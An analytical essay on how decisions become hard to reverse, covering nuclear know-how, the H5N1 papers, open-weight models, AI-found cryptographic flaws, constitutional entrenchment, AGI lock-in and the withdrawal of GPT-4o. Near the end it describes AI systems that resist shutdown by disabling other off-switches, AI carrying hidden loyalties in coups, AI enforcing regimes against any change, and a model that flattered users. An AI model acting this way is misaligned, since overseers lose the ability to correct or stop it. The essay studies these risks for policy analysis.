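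Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine for it. Iraq's nuclear weapons program tested how far purchases could replace skill. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it still had no bomb in 1991, after some fifteen years. Two reasons were a shortage of skilled people and an Israeli air raid that disabled its reactor in 1981.

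MacKenzie and Spinardi add that other industries, especially civil nuclear power, preserve some of the relevant skills, and that they can't rule out a cruder and easier route to a bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. This is a much weaker claim than that the world could forget how to build the bomb, but it still matters because a slow programme gives other governments time to notice it and respond.

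For people who want nuclear disarmament to last, the loss of weapons-making skill is a desirable kind of irreversibility. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes a paper by Ford, who allows that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. But Ford argues that a state which has gone without weapons for a long time may find it terribly hard to relearn how to design them. Both claims can be true, because written knowledge can survive after people lose the skill to use it. However, some strategists want disarmed states to deter one another by staying able to rebuild quickly. Any state that took this advice would keep its designers in practice,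 so their skills would not erode.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people who caught it, but it seldom spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how the virus might come to spread between mammals. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

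The board recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details that could help someone misuse the work. It wanted public health officials to know that the virus could become a pandemic threat, which had been uncertain until then, without telling everyone how to make it one.

Some virologists objected. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes one who argued that a scientific paper exists so that others can repeat the work. He accepted that a published plan for a nuclear weapon might enable a terrorist to build one, but thought these findings enabled only more experiments. In his view, some of the best might come from scientists nobody had heard of, whom a short list of approved readers would have left out.

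In February 2012 the researchers presented further data and clarified their claims at a World Health Organization meeting. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The researchers then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March, when it received new unpublished information about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing.

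This time the NSABB recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's paper appear in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. They no longer thought that the revised papers would enable misuse in the near term, and they thought the findings could help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information useful to public health and would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

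The six dissenters thought the same revised paper by Fouchier would enable misuse directly and soon. They doubted that the benefits would arrive quickly, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. So the members disagreed partly about a factual question, how much the paper would help someone with bad intentions, and partly about timing.

The board's first recommendation, to withhold details, was easier to reverse than its second, to publish. A journal that withholds a detail in December can print it in June, but it cannot take back a detail it has already printed. Withholding kept the choice open while information was still arriving, as preserving the redwood forest does in Arrow and Fisher's example, and some of that information led the board to change its mind. It also meant a delay of some months for any scientist whom the details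 would have helped. The two papers appeared in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

The board also regretted having to decide so late, and urged officials to identify such risks early in research projects, before a manuscript exists. It saw a pressing need for a way to share sensitive findings only with people who legitimately need them, and noted that nobody had yet built one, partly for legal reasons. Without one, the practical options were to share the findings with everyone or almost no one.

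### Files that work by themselves

Anyone can copy an open-weight model's file, just as they can copy a published paper. Unlike a paper, the model can also perform tasks for people who haven't learned how to do them.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that once a model's weights are public, there is no way to roll back every copy or to make sure that every copy gets safety updates. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights were already public, the company could comply by taking down its own download page and asking others to do the same, but the copies on private computers would keep working.

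In some ways a downloaded model is still easier to contain than a fact. Running it requires hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so most people would have to rent computers from companies that could refuse them. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, because its knowledge of the world stops at its training and newer models surpass it.

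Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Kimi had been 64 days behind and Ergo 175. Earlier releases in his list range from 71 days (Llama 3.1) to 130 (DeepSeek-R1).

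The lag varies by skill. In an October 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

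The lag gives developers time to reverse decisions about access to a dangerous ability. While only closed models have the ability, their developers can refuse a customer or tighten the safeguards for everyone. Once an open-weight model has it too, they can do that only for their own customers. For instance, a closed model first reached Kimi's score on 1 September 2026. Companies then had until 4 November, when Kimi's weights came out, to decide who should have that level of ability.

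A model remains just as capable as it ages, even though it becomes less impressive. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software today will find the same flaw in five years if the hospital is still running that software, so an old model becomes harmless only if its targets improve.

Defenses may improve too slowly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before users received them, which let people inspect the repairs but also showed attackers where the flaws were.

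### A weakness that two laboratories found

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet data private and proves who sent a message (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

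This is a clear case of rediscovery. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and were always there to be found. If either company had found them first and kept quiet, its silence would not have stopped the other from finding them. Two discoveries by the two leading American laboratories do not prove that a third is close, but the companies point out that other countries have laboratories too.

The companies' announcement named no algorithm, but anyone who reads it now knows that there is something to find and that an AI model can help find it. This makes a search more attractive, as the first nuclear tests did. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, because they had to give a reason for asking the whole internet to replace its cryptography.

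Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers no targets. Publication also let other people check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The public can't check the December methods this way while they remain secret.

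### Changing the locks

The two companies' researchers cannot unlearn the weaknesses they found, which may one day become common knowledge if others find them too. The remedy is to stop relying on the weak algorithms. New standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. On 2 December the US government urged organizations to adopt the new standards as soon as possible, and eight large technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

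If everyone moved off the vulnerable systems in time, a textbook could describe their weaknesses in full and do little damage. The knowledge still could not be recalled, but adapting to it would have made most of its harmful consequences avoidable.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is strong when defenders can act on what they learn before others find it. Green made a related point in July, quoted in Willison (2026), that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already moving to new standards.

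Goldwasser's argument is less persuasive where defenders have no alternative to switch to. Cryptographers had replacement standards ready before anyone announced the weaknesses, but nobody can give people new immune systems, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A bank can also replace an algorithm on advice, without learning how the attack works, whereas the majority of the H5N1 board thought that health officials needed the findings themselves, so whatever helped defenders would also have reached attackers. The argument also assumes that rivals would reach the same results anyway. If they depend on the leading laboratories' published work or copied models, slower research at those laboratories could delay them as well.

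Adaptation also has to happen faster than the ability to attack spreads. Suppose that 10% of the remaining vulnerable computers are repaired each week. After 13 weeks, about the lag that Raschka found for Kimi, 25% are still vulnerable. After 26 weeks, the low end of Barry's estimate, 6% are, or 60 million machines out of a billion. The repair rate is invented, but the last machines to change are often those in hospitals and waterworks, where replacing anything is slow. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that such organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. By the end of October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of serious vulnerabilities that had stretched the specialists who respond to attacks.

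If the December weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who recorded private messages sent under the old algorithms could one day read them, no matter how quickly the senders switch to new ones. Some of those messages will be worthless by then, but a medical record or the name of an informant may still be valuable.

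## Political entrenchment

In politics, somebody often wants a decision to last and deliberately makes it hard for later majorities to change. Slow ecosystems, sunk costs and copied files can also make a decision hard to undo, even when nobody wants it to last. The constitution with the unamendable time zone was invented, but real politicians try to protect their policies, their parties and themselves in the same way.

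### Entrenchment by rules and by power

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call a law, party or official entrenched only when something prevents a present majority from getting its way. A law may last a long time because it is popular. They point out that laws against homicide endure because most voters still want them.

In formal entrenchment, the obstacle to change is a legal rule about how changes are made. An amendment to the US Constitution needs supermajorities in Congress and among the states. Legislators also use formal rules when they redraw electoral districts to protect their own seats. According to one study that Levinson and Sachs cite, parties in full control of a US state drew maps that gave them, on average, about 6% more seats than their opponents' maps would have.

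In functional entrenchment, the rules for making changes stay the same but the balance of power shifts. Politicians can strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. In 2011 the Republican majority in Wisconsin's legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Politicians can also change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law, or hand decisions to a court or agency that shares their views.

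Social Security, the US public pension, may be the best-known case of functional entrenchment. Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute, but the programme created a large group of people who depend on it and defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. Levinson and Sachs allow that it may also have survived because most Americans still like it, in which case it would be no more entrenched than laws against homicide.

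Wealth can entrench people in a similar way. *Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019) examines how changes at the foundations of a society become hard to reverse, and includes aristocracy among its cases. Aristocrats often relied on primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the estate. If a family with 10,000 acres divided its land equally among three sons in every generation, each great-great-grandson would own about 123 acres. Under primogeniture, one of them would own all 10,000, along with whatever influence came with the land. Starr adds that people sometimes overturn such arrangements.

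Whether something counts as entrenched also depends on how hard change would normally be. The US Constitution is clearly entrenched if the standard for comparison is a procedure that follows the wishes of the majority. It may not be if the standard is how hard the arrangement was to create, since the Constitution needed broad support to come into force. The exception is the rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without consenting.

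### Germany's unamendable clause

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The act got the two-thirds majority it needed after the police had arrested many Communist deputies. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was meant to prevent anyone from abolishing democracy by legal means again.

Germany has three levels of difficulty for changing its laws. A simple majority can usually pass an ordinary law. An amendment to the Basic Law, the constitution, needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity,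 democracy and the rule of law.

Hohnerlein notes in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* that lawyers in many countries assume that clauses barring amendments to parts of a constitution also protect themselves. Otherwise, parliament might be able to delete such a clause and then amend whatever it protected. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, for example, doesn't list itself among the things it protects. If the lawyers are right, there is no legal way to change the protected parts within the existing constitution.

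The Basic Law can be replaced under Article 146, which provides that it ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court said that Germany could join a European federal state only if its people decided to in this way. Parliament cannot amend the principles, but lawyers disagree about whether the people could drop them by adopting a new constitution.

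The rest of the Basic Law is less rigid than its two-thirds amendment rule suggests. Hohnerlein reports that German politicians change the provisions on the division of powers between the federation and the states every few years, but changes to fundamental rights have been rare and highly contested. The same rule applies to both, so the difference must come from politics and from people's respect for the rights provisions.

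Article 79(3) works only if judges, officials and soldiers obey it. If it had existed in 1933, a court could have declared the Enabling Act void, but someone would still have had to enforce the ruling against a government that controlled the police.

### Binding later majorities

Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* describes a dispute between Stephen Holmes and Jeremy Waldron about whether a democracy may bind itself with a constitution that is hard to change. Holmes argued that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and that no decision would hold if every losing side could reopen the procedure. In his view, founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations govern themselves.

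Defenders of constitutions also compare them to the ropes that held Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. A nation may likewise want protection from its own future panics. Waldron replied that panics are short, so a rule that delays decisions would be enough. Ulysses also knew that he would be out of his mind, whereas a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be thinking as clearly as they did. The crew had precise orders, while judges must interpret abstract principles on which reasonable people differ.

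Kis accepts these differences but thinks Holmes's position survives them. The founders only need good reason to think that one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, and they needn't believe that later majorities will be irrational. Kis also argues that Waldron's objections would rule out elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because representatives also disagree with many voters and use their own judgement. Kis's argument is a good reply to the claim that a democracy can never bind itself, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to bind, because people who disagree about policy will often disagree about which procedure gets policy right.

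The other main objection to entrenchment is that it denies later citizens an equal say. The Bundestag has 630 members. If all of them vote, 316 can pass an ordinary law, but a constitutional amendment takes 420, so 211 can block it. A vote against an amendment therefore counts for about as much as two votes for it, whatever the merits of the text. Hohnerlein thinks that simple majority rule follows from the equality of citizens. *The Eternal Power Elite*, Wolfe's review of Starr's book, makes the related point that in normal democratic politics the losers know they can win next time.

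Some theorists argue that constitutions deserve extra protection because they come from a broader consensus than ordinary laws do. Hohnerlein rejects this, since it would let founders entrench anything they happened to agree on. In his view, legitimacy depends on what is entrenched. A constitution can properly set standards, such as guarantees of the democratic process and of respect for individuals, that make majority laws justifiable to everyone, including those who lose the vote. Entrenching cultural traditions or economic policies is much harder to defend, because it commits everyone to views that only some citizens hold.

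By this test, Article 79(3)'s protection of dignity and democracy is easier to justify than its protection of the states' role in making laws. A clause that protected the democratic process would also help later majorities change everything else, so making a few decisions hard to revise may make it easier for a society to revise the others.

### How entrenched regimes have ended

Knowing what has ended past regimes helps in judging whether one could last indefinitely. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020) covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 states and territories from 1789 to 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules essential for selecting leaders. Regimes most often ended through coups or through transformations guided by the people in power. They were more likely to break down in poor countries and in countries with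 shrinking economies.

The number of regimes depends on how much has to change before one is considered over. In an earlier version of their paper, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) compared their data with Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* (2014) and counted 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues had 487 autocracies and democratic periods for the same countries and years. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues count new regimes after the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and after the coup of 1953.

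The Iranian monarchy fell in February 1979, after millions of people had joined strikes and protests, the Shah had fled, and the army had declared itself neutral. Rulers depend on people to carry out their orders, and lose most of their power when those people stop. Outsiders have ended other regimes, as the Allies did in Nazi Germany in 1945. Values can change too. White South Africans had voted for apartheid governments for decades, but in 1992, after years of protest and sanctions, more than two-thirds of those who voted in a referendum supported negotiating an end to white rule.

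Regimes usually survive the death of a ruler in office, at least at first. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still intact at the end of the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's article of the same title. Good Authority reports that coups took place in 6% of the years in which a ruler died in office, compared with 32% when rulers left in other ways. Even in dictatorships built around one person, the regime survives the leader's death about 80% of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

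The comparison probably understates the effect of death, because the other exits include coups and civil wars, which often aim to destroy the regime. Dictators who keep power until they die also tend to have strong regimes. One year is also too short to show slower changes. Spain's regime was in place a year after Francisco Franco died in November 1975, but the country held free elections in June 1977. Death may matter over decades because it keeps replacing powerful people with others who want something different.

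*Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and finds that theories in which rulers deliberately share or give up power can explain at most about a third of them. It attributes most of the others to mistakes by rulers who were trying to keep power.

### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that it would make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. By lock-in they mean that some feature of the long-run future was very uncertain before a certain time and is much less uncertain afterwards. This is broader than technological lock-in, since the feature could be a form of government or a set of values. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's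 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and it needs roughly these premises:

1. People can build an AGI that understands a detailed set of goals, such as a constitution, and reliably pursues them.
2. People or machines can preserve that AGI exactly and correct any later system that departs from its goals.
3. AI systems with these goals can do the work of soldiers, police and officials.
4. No rival can overthrow the regime that controls them.
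5. The regime can foresee or survive natural disasters, new inventions and its own mistakes.

If all five are true, whoever sets up the regime can make its goals last for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any such goals for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

The technical part of the second premise is the easiest to support. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so its owners can keep identical copies and compare them. Suppose a model takes up 8 trillion bits, and every bit in every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing by accident in a year. If a machine compares seven copies each year and resets each bit to the value most copies have, a bit is permanently corrupted only when it changes in at least four copies in the same year. The chance of this happening to any bit in a million years is about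 1 in 3,600. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not hold if an enemy attacked all of them at once.

Human institutions preserve words much better than intentions. Judges can still read the US Constitution, but they disagree about what its framers would say about, for example, a search of someone's phone. A stored AGI could answer such questions itself. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

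The third premise concerns the army's choice in Iran. If machines enforce the regime's rule and have the goals it wants them to have, no soldier needs to decide whether to fire on a crowd. If machines also do most of the work, the regime depends less on its citizens' labour and taxes, so strikes put much less pressure on it.

MacAskill adds several ways values might persist. Powerful people might stop ageing or make copies of themselves. He imagines a Stalin who trained an AI to imitate him closely and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. Or a regime might design its citizens, most of whom would be AI systems, to agree with it, so it would not need to watch them.

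Levinson and Sachs's definition of entrenchment fits this last case poorly. They take people's preferences as given, however those came about, and ask only whether the majority gets its way. A population designed to love its ruler would always get its way, so by their definition nobody would have entrenched anything. They set aside changes in preferences to keep the concept manageable, which is reasonable for US election law but less so for a technology that might let a government choose what its citizens want.

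### Seizing power with AI

A lasting regime must first come to power, and nearly everyone who has staged a coup has needed many helpers. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. They describe three dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that one person. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people, including the army, use. A small group could have sole access to the most capable AI, giving it an unmatched advantage in planning, weapons design and hacking.

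Suppose a general needs 500 officers to join a coup, and each one has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot beforehand. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI systems did most of the officers' work and the general needed only ten of them, that chance would be about 90%. Real plotters choose their helpers carefully, so the first figure is too low, but a plot with fewer helpers is still easier to hide.

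Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that would give AI systems something like the officers' ability to refuse. Developers would train the systems not to help with coups, outside experts would check them for hidden loyalties, and several parties would have access to the most capable ones. The safeguards would need to be in place before AI systems hold much of the power, because a successful plotter could abolish them.

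### Objections and replies

The first premise assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI the goals they want, which they can't yet do. A regime might therefore preserve goals that its founders did not intend. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises the related problem that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, so AI systems with other aims could take power for themselves. This is a serious objection to the idea that a dictator could lock in chosen values, but a weaker one to lock-in itself, because a mistaken goal could last just as long as an intended one.

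Even a correct goal might drift, since a system that learns about a changing world also changes. MacAskill proposes regularly reloading the original AGI to check the newer ones. But the original would know nothing about events after its training and might misjudge them, and learning about them might change it too. A German lawyer from 1949 would likewise have to learn about encryption before ruling on a case about it. The founders could reload a fresh copy for each case and teach it only what that case required, but the teachers would then influence its rulings. Whether this would cause slow drift or only small errors is an open technical question.

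The fourth premise is less secure if several states have advanced AI, because each might try to overturn what the others had entrenched. MacAskill considers a single dominant power reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development. He adds that lock-in doesn't require a single dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build it into all their military and police AI, provided each could verify the other's systems. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that every state could keep what it had. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, and he relies on future technology to make it last. Each state might then be locked into its own values, even though no single set had prevailed worldwide.

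The fifth premise has to cover events that nobody has thought of. MacAskill replies that surprises should become rarer, because better forecasting would prevent many mistakes and a civilization that had discovered nearly everything would face no further disruptive inventions. He may be right about the distant future, but the regime must first survive a period of very rapid invention. His answer is "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40.

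Whether leaders can keep power forever depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If that chance halves in each later period, the chance that they never lose power is about 81%. If it stays at 10% in each period, they have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and are certain to lose power eventually. We have no data from any regime on which case is more realistic.

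Forecasts over such long spans are generally weak. A regime with a constant risk of collapse would need that risk to be only about 1 in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The data on regimes cover little more than two centuries. Holden Karnofsky argues that this century may be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as a weak point in his case and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

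MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball still ends up in one slot. The analogy assumes that history will eventually settle. He also replies to people who think long-run forecasts are hopeless but still want to prevent AI from taking over from humans. They already assume that a civilization run by AI would be worse for a very long time, so they can't consistently rule out similar judgements about human governments. He doesn't claim certainty. He expects this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, by about a third.

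Finnveden and colleagues make the more modest claim that such lock-in would be feasible. The objections don't refute this claim, but it still depends on technology that doesn't exist and on five premises all being true. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. The premises are probably not independent, since very capable AI would make most of them more likely together, and that would raise the figure.

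### How permanent entrenchment can be

Ordinary entrenchment is a matter of degree. A coalition can repeal Social Security if it is willing to lose votes. Germans can amend most of their constitution with a two-thirds majority, and could perhaps change the principles it protects from amendment by adopting a new one. Even a brutal dictatorship depends on people who may one day refuse orders. Reversal in these cases is slow or difficult, but some group of people could still achieve it.

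Under the AI argument, entrenchment could come closer to the categorical irreversibility that Buhr and colleagues found in discussions of extinction. It might still be fully reversible for the rulers, though not for anyone else. MacAskill points out that they could change their minds about how to shape society, and that the problem is that they won't. If they had also handed enforcement to AI systems built to refuse any change to the founding goals, even they could not reverse it.

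People could also use the same technology for limited commitments. Two governments might sign an AI-enforced treaty that expires after 20 years, and the AI would enforce the expiry date as reliably as the other terms. But one party could use those 20 years to make sure it never has to negotiate again. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, a regime's hold on power could become irreversible while it still looks temporary.

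## Which steps in deploying transformative AI could be undone

A regime that used AI to make itself permanent would come after many smaller decisions, most of them made by companies. Deploying AI involves at least six steps. A developer trains a model, uses it internally and sells access to it through its own servers. It may also release the model's weights for anyone to download, though many developers never do. Firms and governments build the model into their work and may eventually let it make decisions that people used to make. The order of these steps varies.

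### Scoring the steps

The table applies the five questions used earlier for the autopilot, the fighter jet and the internet. Again, 2 means flexible, 1 rigid and 0 precluded. Handing over decisions has two rows, one for authority that people can take back and one for authority that they can't. The scores are rough judgements and assume that the AI system does nothing to stop people from reversing the step.

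| Step | Main kind of irreversibility | How long effects last | Cost of revoking | Substitutes | Who can reverse it | How long the window is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Informational | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2: until someone copies the file |
| Use inside the developer | Informational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1: until discoveries spread |
| Access through the developer's servers | Technological lock-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2: while the developer runs the servers |
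| Release of weights | Informational | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0: closes soon after release |
| Integration into firms and the state | Technological lock-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1: while people can still do the work |
| Handing over decisions that people can overrule | Technological lock-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1: while people can still judge the decisions |
| Handing over final decisions | Political entrenchment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0: closes at the handover |

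A newly trained model is a file that does nothing until someone runs it. The developer can delete it and lose only the cost of training. The table leaves out ecological change because it depends mostly on what people use a model for, not on any single step.

A developer can stop using a model internally at any time, but it keeps what the model has already produced, including code and discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Withdrawing Claude would leave that code in place, but fewer people would have written any of it.

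Releasing weights is the least reversible of the ordinary steps because nobody can recall the copies. It gets a 1 for substitutes because defenders can sometimes replace whatever the model could attack. Integration is easier to reverse for one firm than for an economy. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. He gave departments that already relied on them, such as Defense, six months to stop. A judge suspended the order in March, but the six-month allowance indicates how long the government thought it would need to change one supplier.

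Releasing weights and handing over final decisions have the same scores, but the scores measure only reversibility. The weights of a weak model could circulate forever without hurting anyone.

### Three withdrawals of one model

OpenAI has withdrawn its model GPT-4o, or a version of it, from its chatbot ChatGPT three times. The company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th, a process that took about 24 hours. There was little resistance because most users who had noticed the change wanted the old version back. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's bad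 advice.

The second withdrawal was much less popular. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. People had been using GPT-4o for almost fifteen months, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back, and by 13 August they had it. He promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

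On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that was several hundred thousand people. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide, so keeping the model also had a downside. Many users protested again and thousands signed petitions, but this time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

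All three withdrawals were technically easy, and OpenAI could restore the model in August because it had kept the file. The difficulty came from users, and it was low in April, high in August and lower again by February, when most people had moved to newer models. Most of these users had formed a habit of using GPT-4o but had built little else around it. A hospital that had reorganized its admissions around a model would have stronger reasons to object and would probably need more than fifteen days' notice.

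### Legal powers to withdraw a model

OpenAI chose to make these withdrawals, but in some places public authorities can order one. The European Union's AI Act gives the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, providers have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

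The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting the system back from the organizations using it, or disabling it. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, national authorities can order either step, normally to be completed within 15 working days. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028.

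These powers mostly begin at the third step, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise earlier, during internal use, often long before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). At the fourth step, a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

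The United States has no general law for recalling AI models, so agencies use older laws. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' photos without proper consent. In December 2023, after an investigation by the road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their driver-assistance software and carried out the recall through a software update. Privacy law can have a similar effect. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing personal data from Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks until the company made changes.

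New powers may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, says that his company and other safety advocates have mostly supported measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, and that these are not enough. In Arrow and Fisher's redwood example, such measures keep the forest standing only if someone uses the time to decide what to do with it.

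### A system that prevents its own reversal

The scores in the table assume that the AI system is passive. A sufficiently capable system might instead act to keep itself running, or to keep authority that people had given it. Researchers call this loss of control. It is a self-maintained irreversibility, because the system itself prevents people from shutting it down or taking back its authority.

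None of the four kinds describes this well. Cane toads are hard to remove, but they don't plan ways to avoid capture. Users of an old technology may resist change, but will accept a good enough replacement. Political entrenchment comes closest because rulers also defend their position, but they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey.

Having several ways to reverse a step helps much less against an opponent than against an accident. Suppose operators have ten ways to switch a system off, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the system responds to the first attempt by disabling the other nine, the chance falls to 50%. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability measure has a similar limit, since it averages over chance outcomes and doesn't account for anyone trying to prevent a return to an earlier state.

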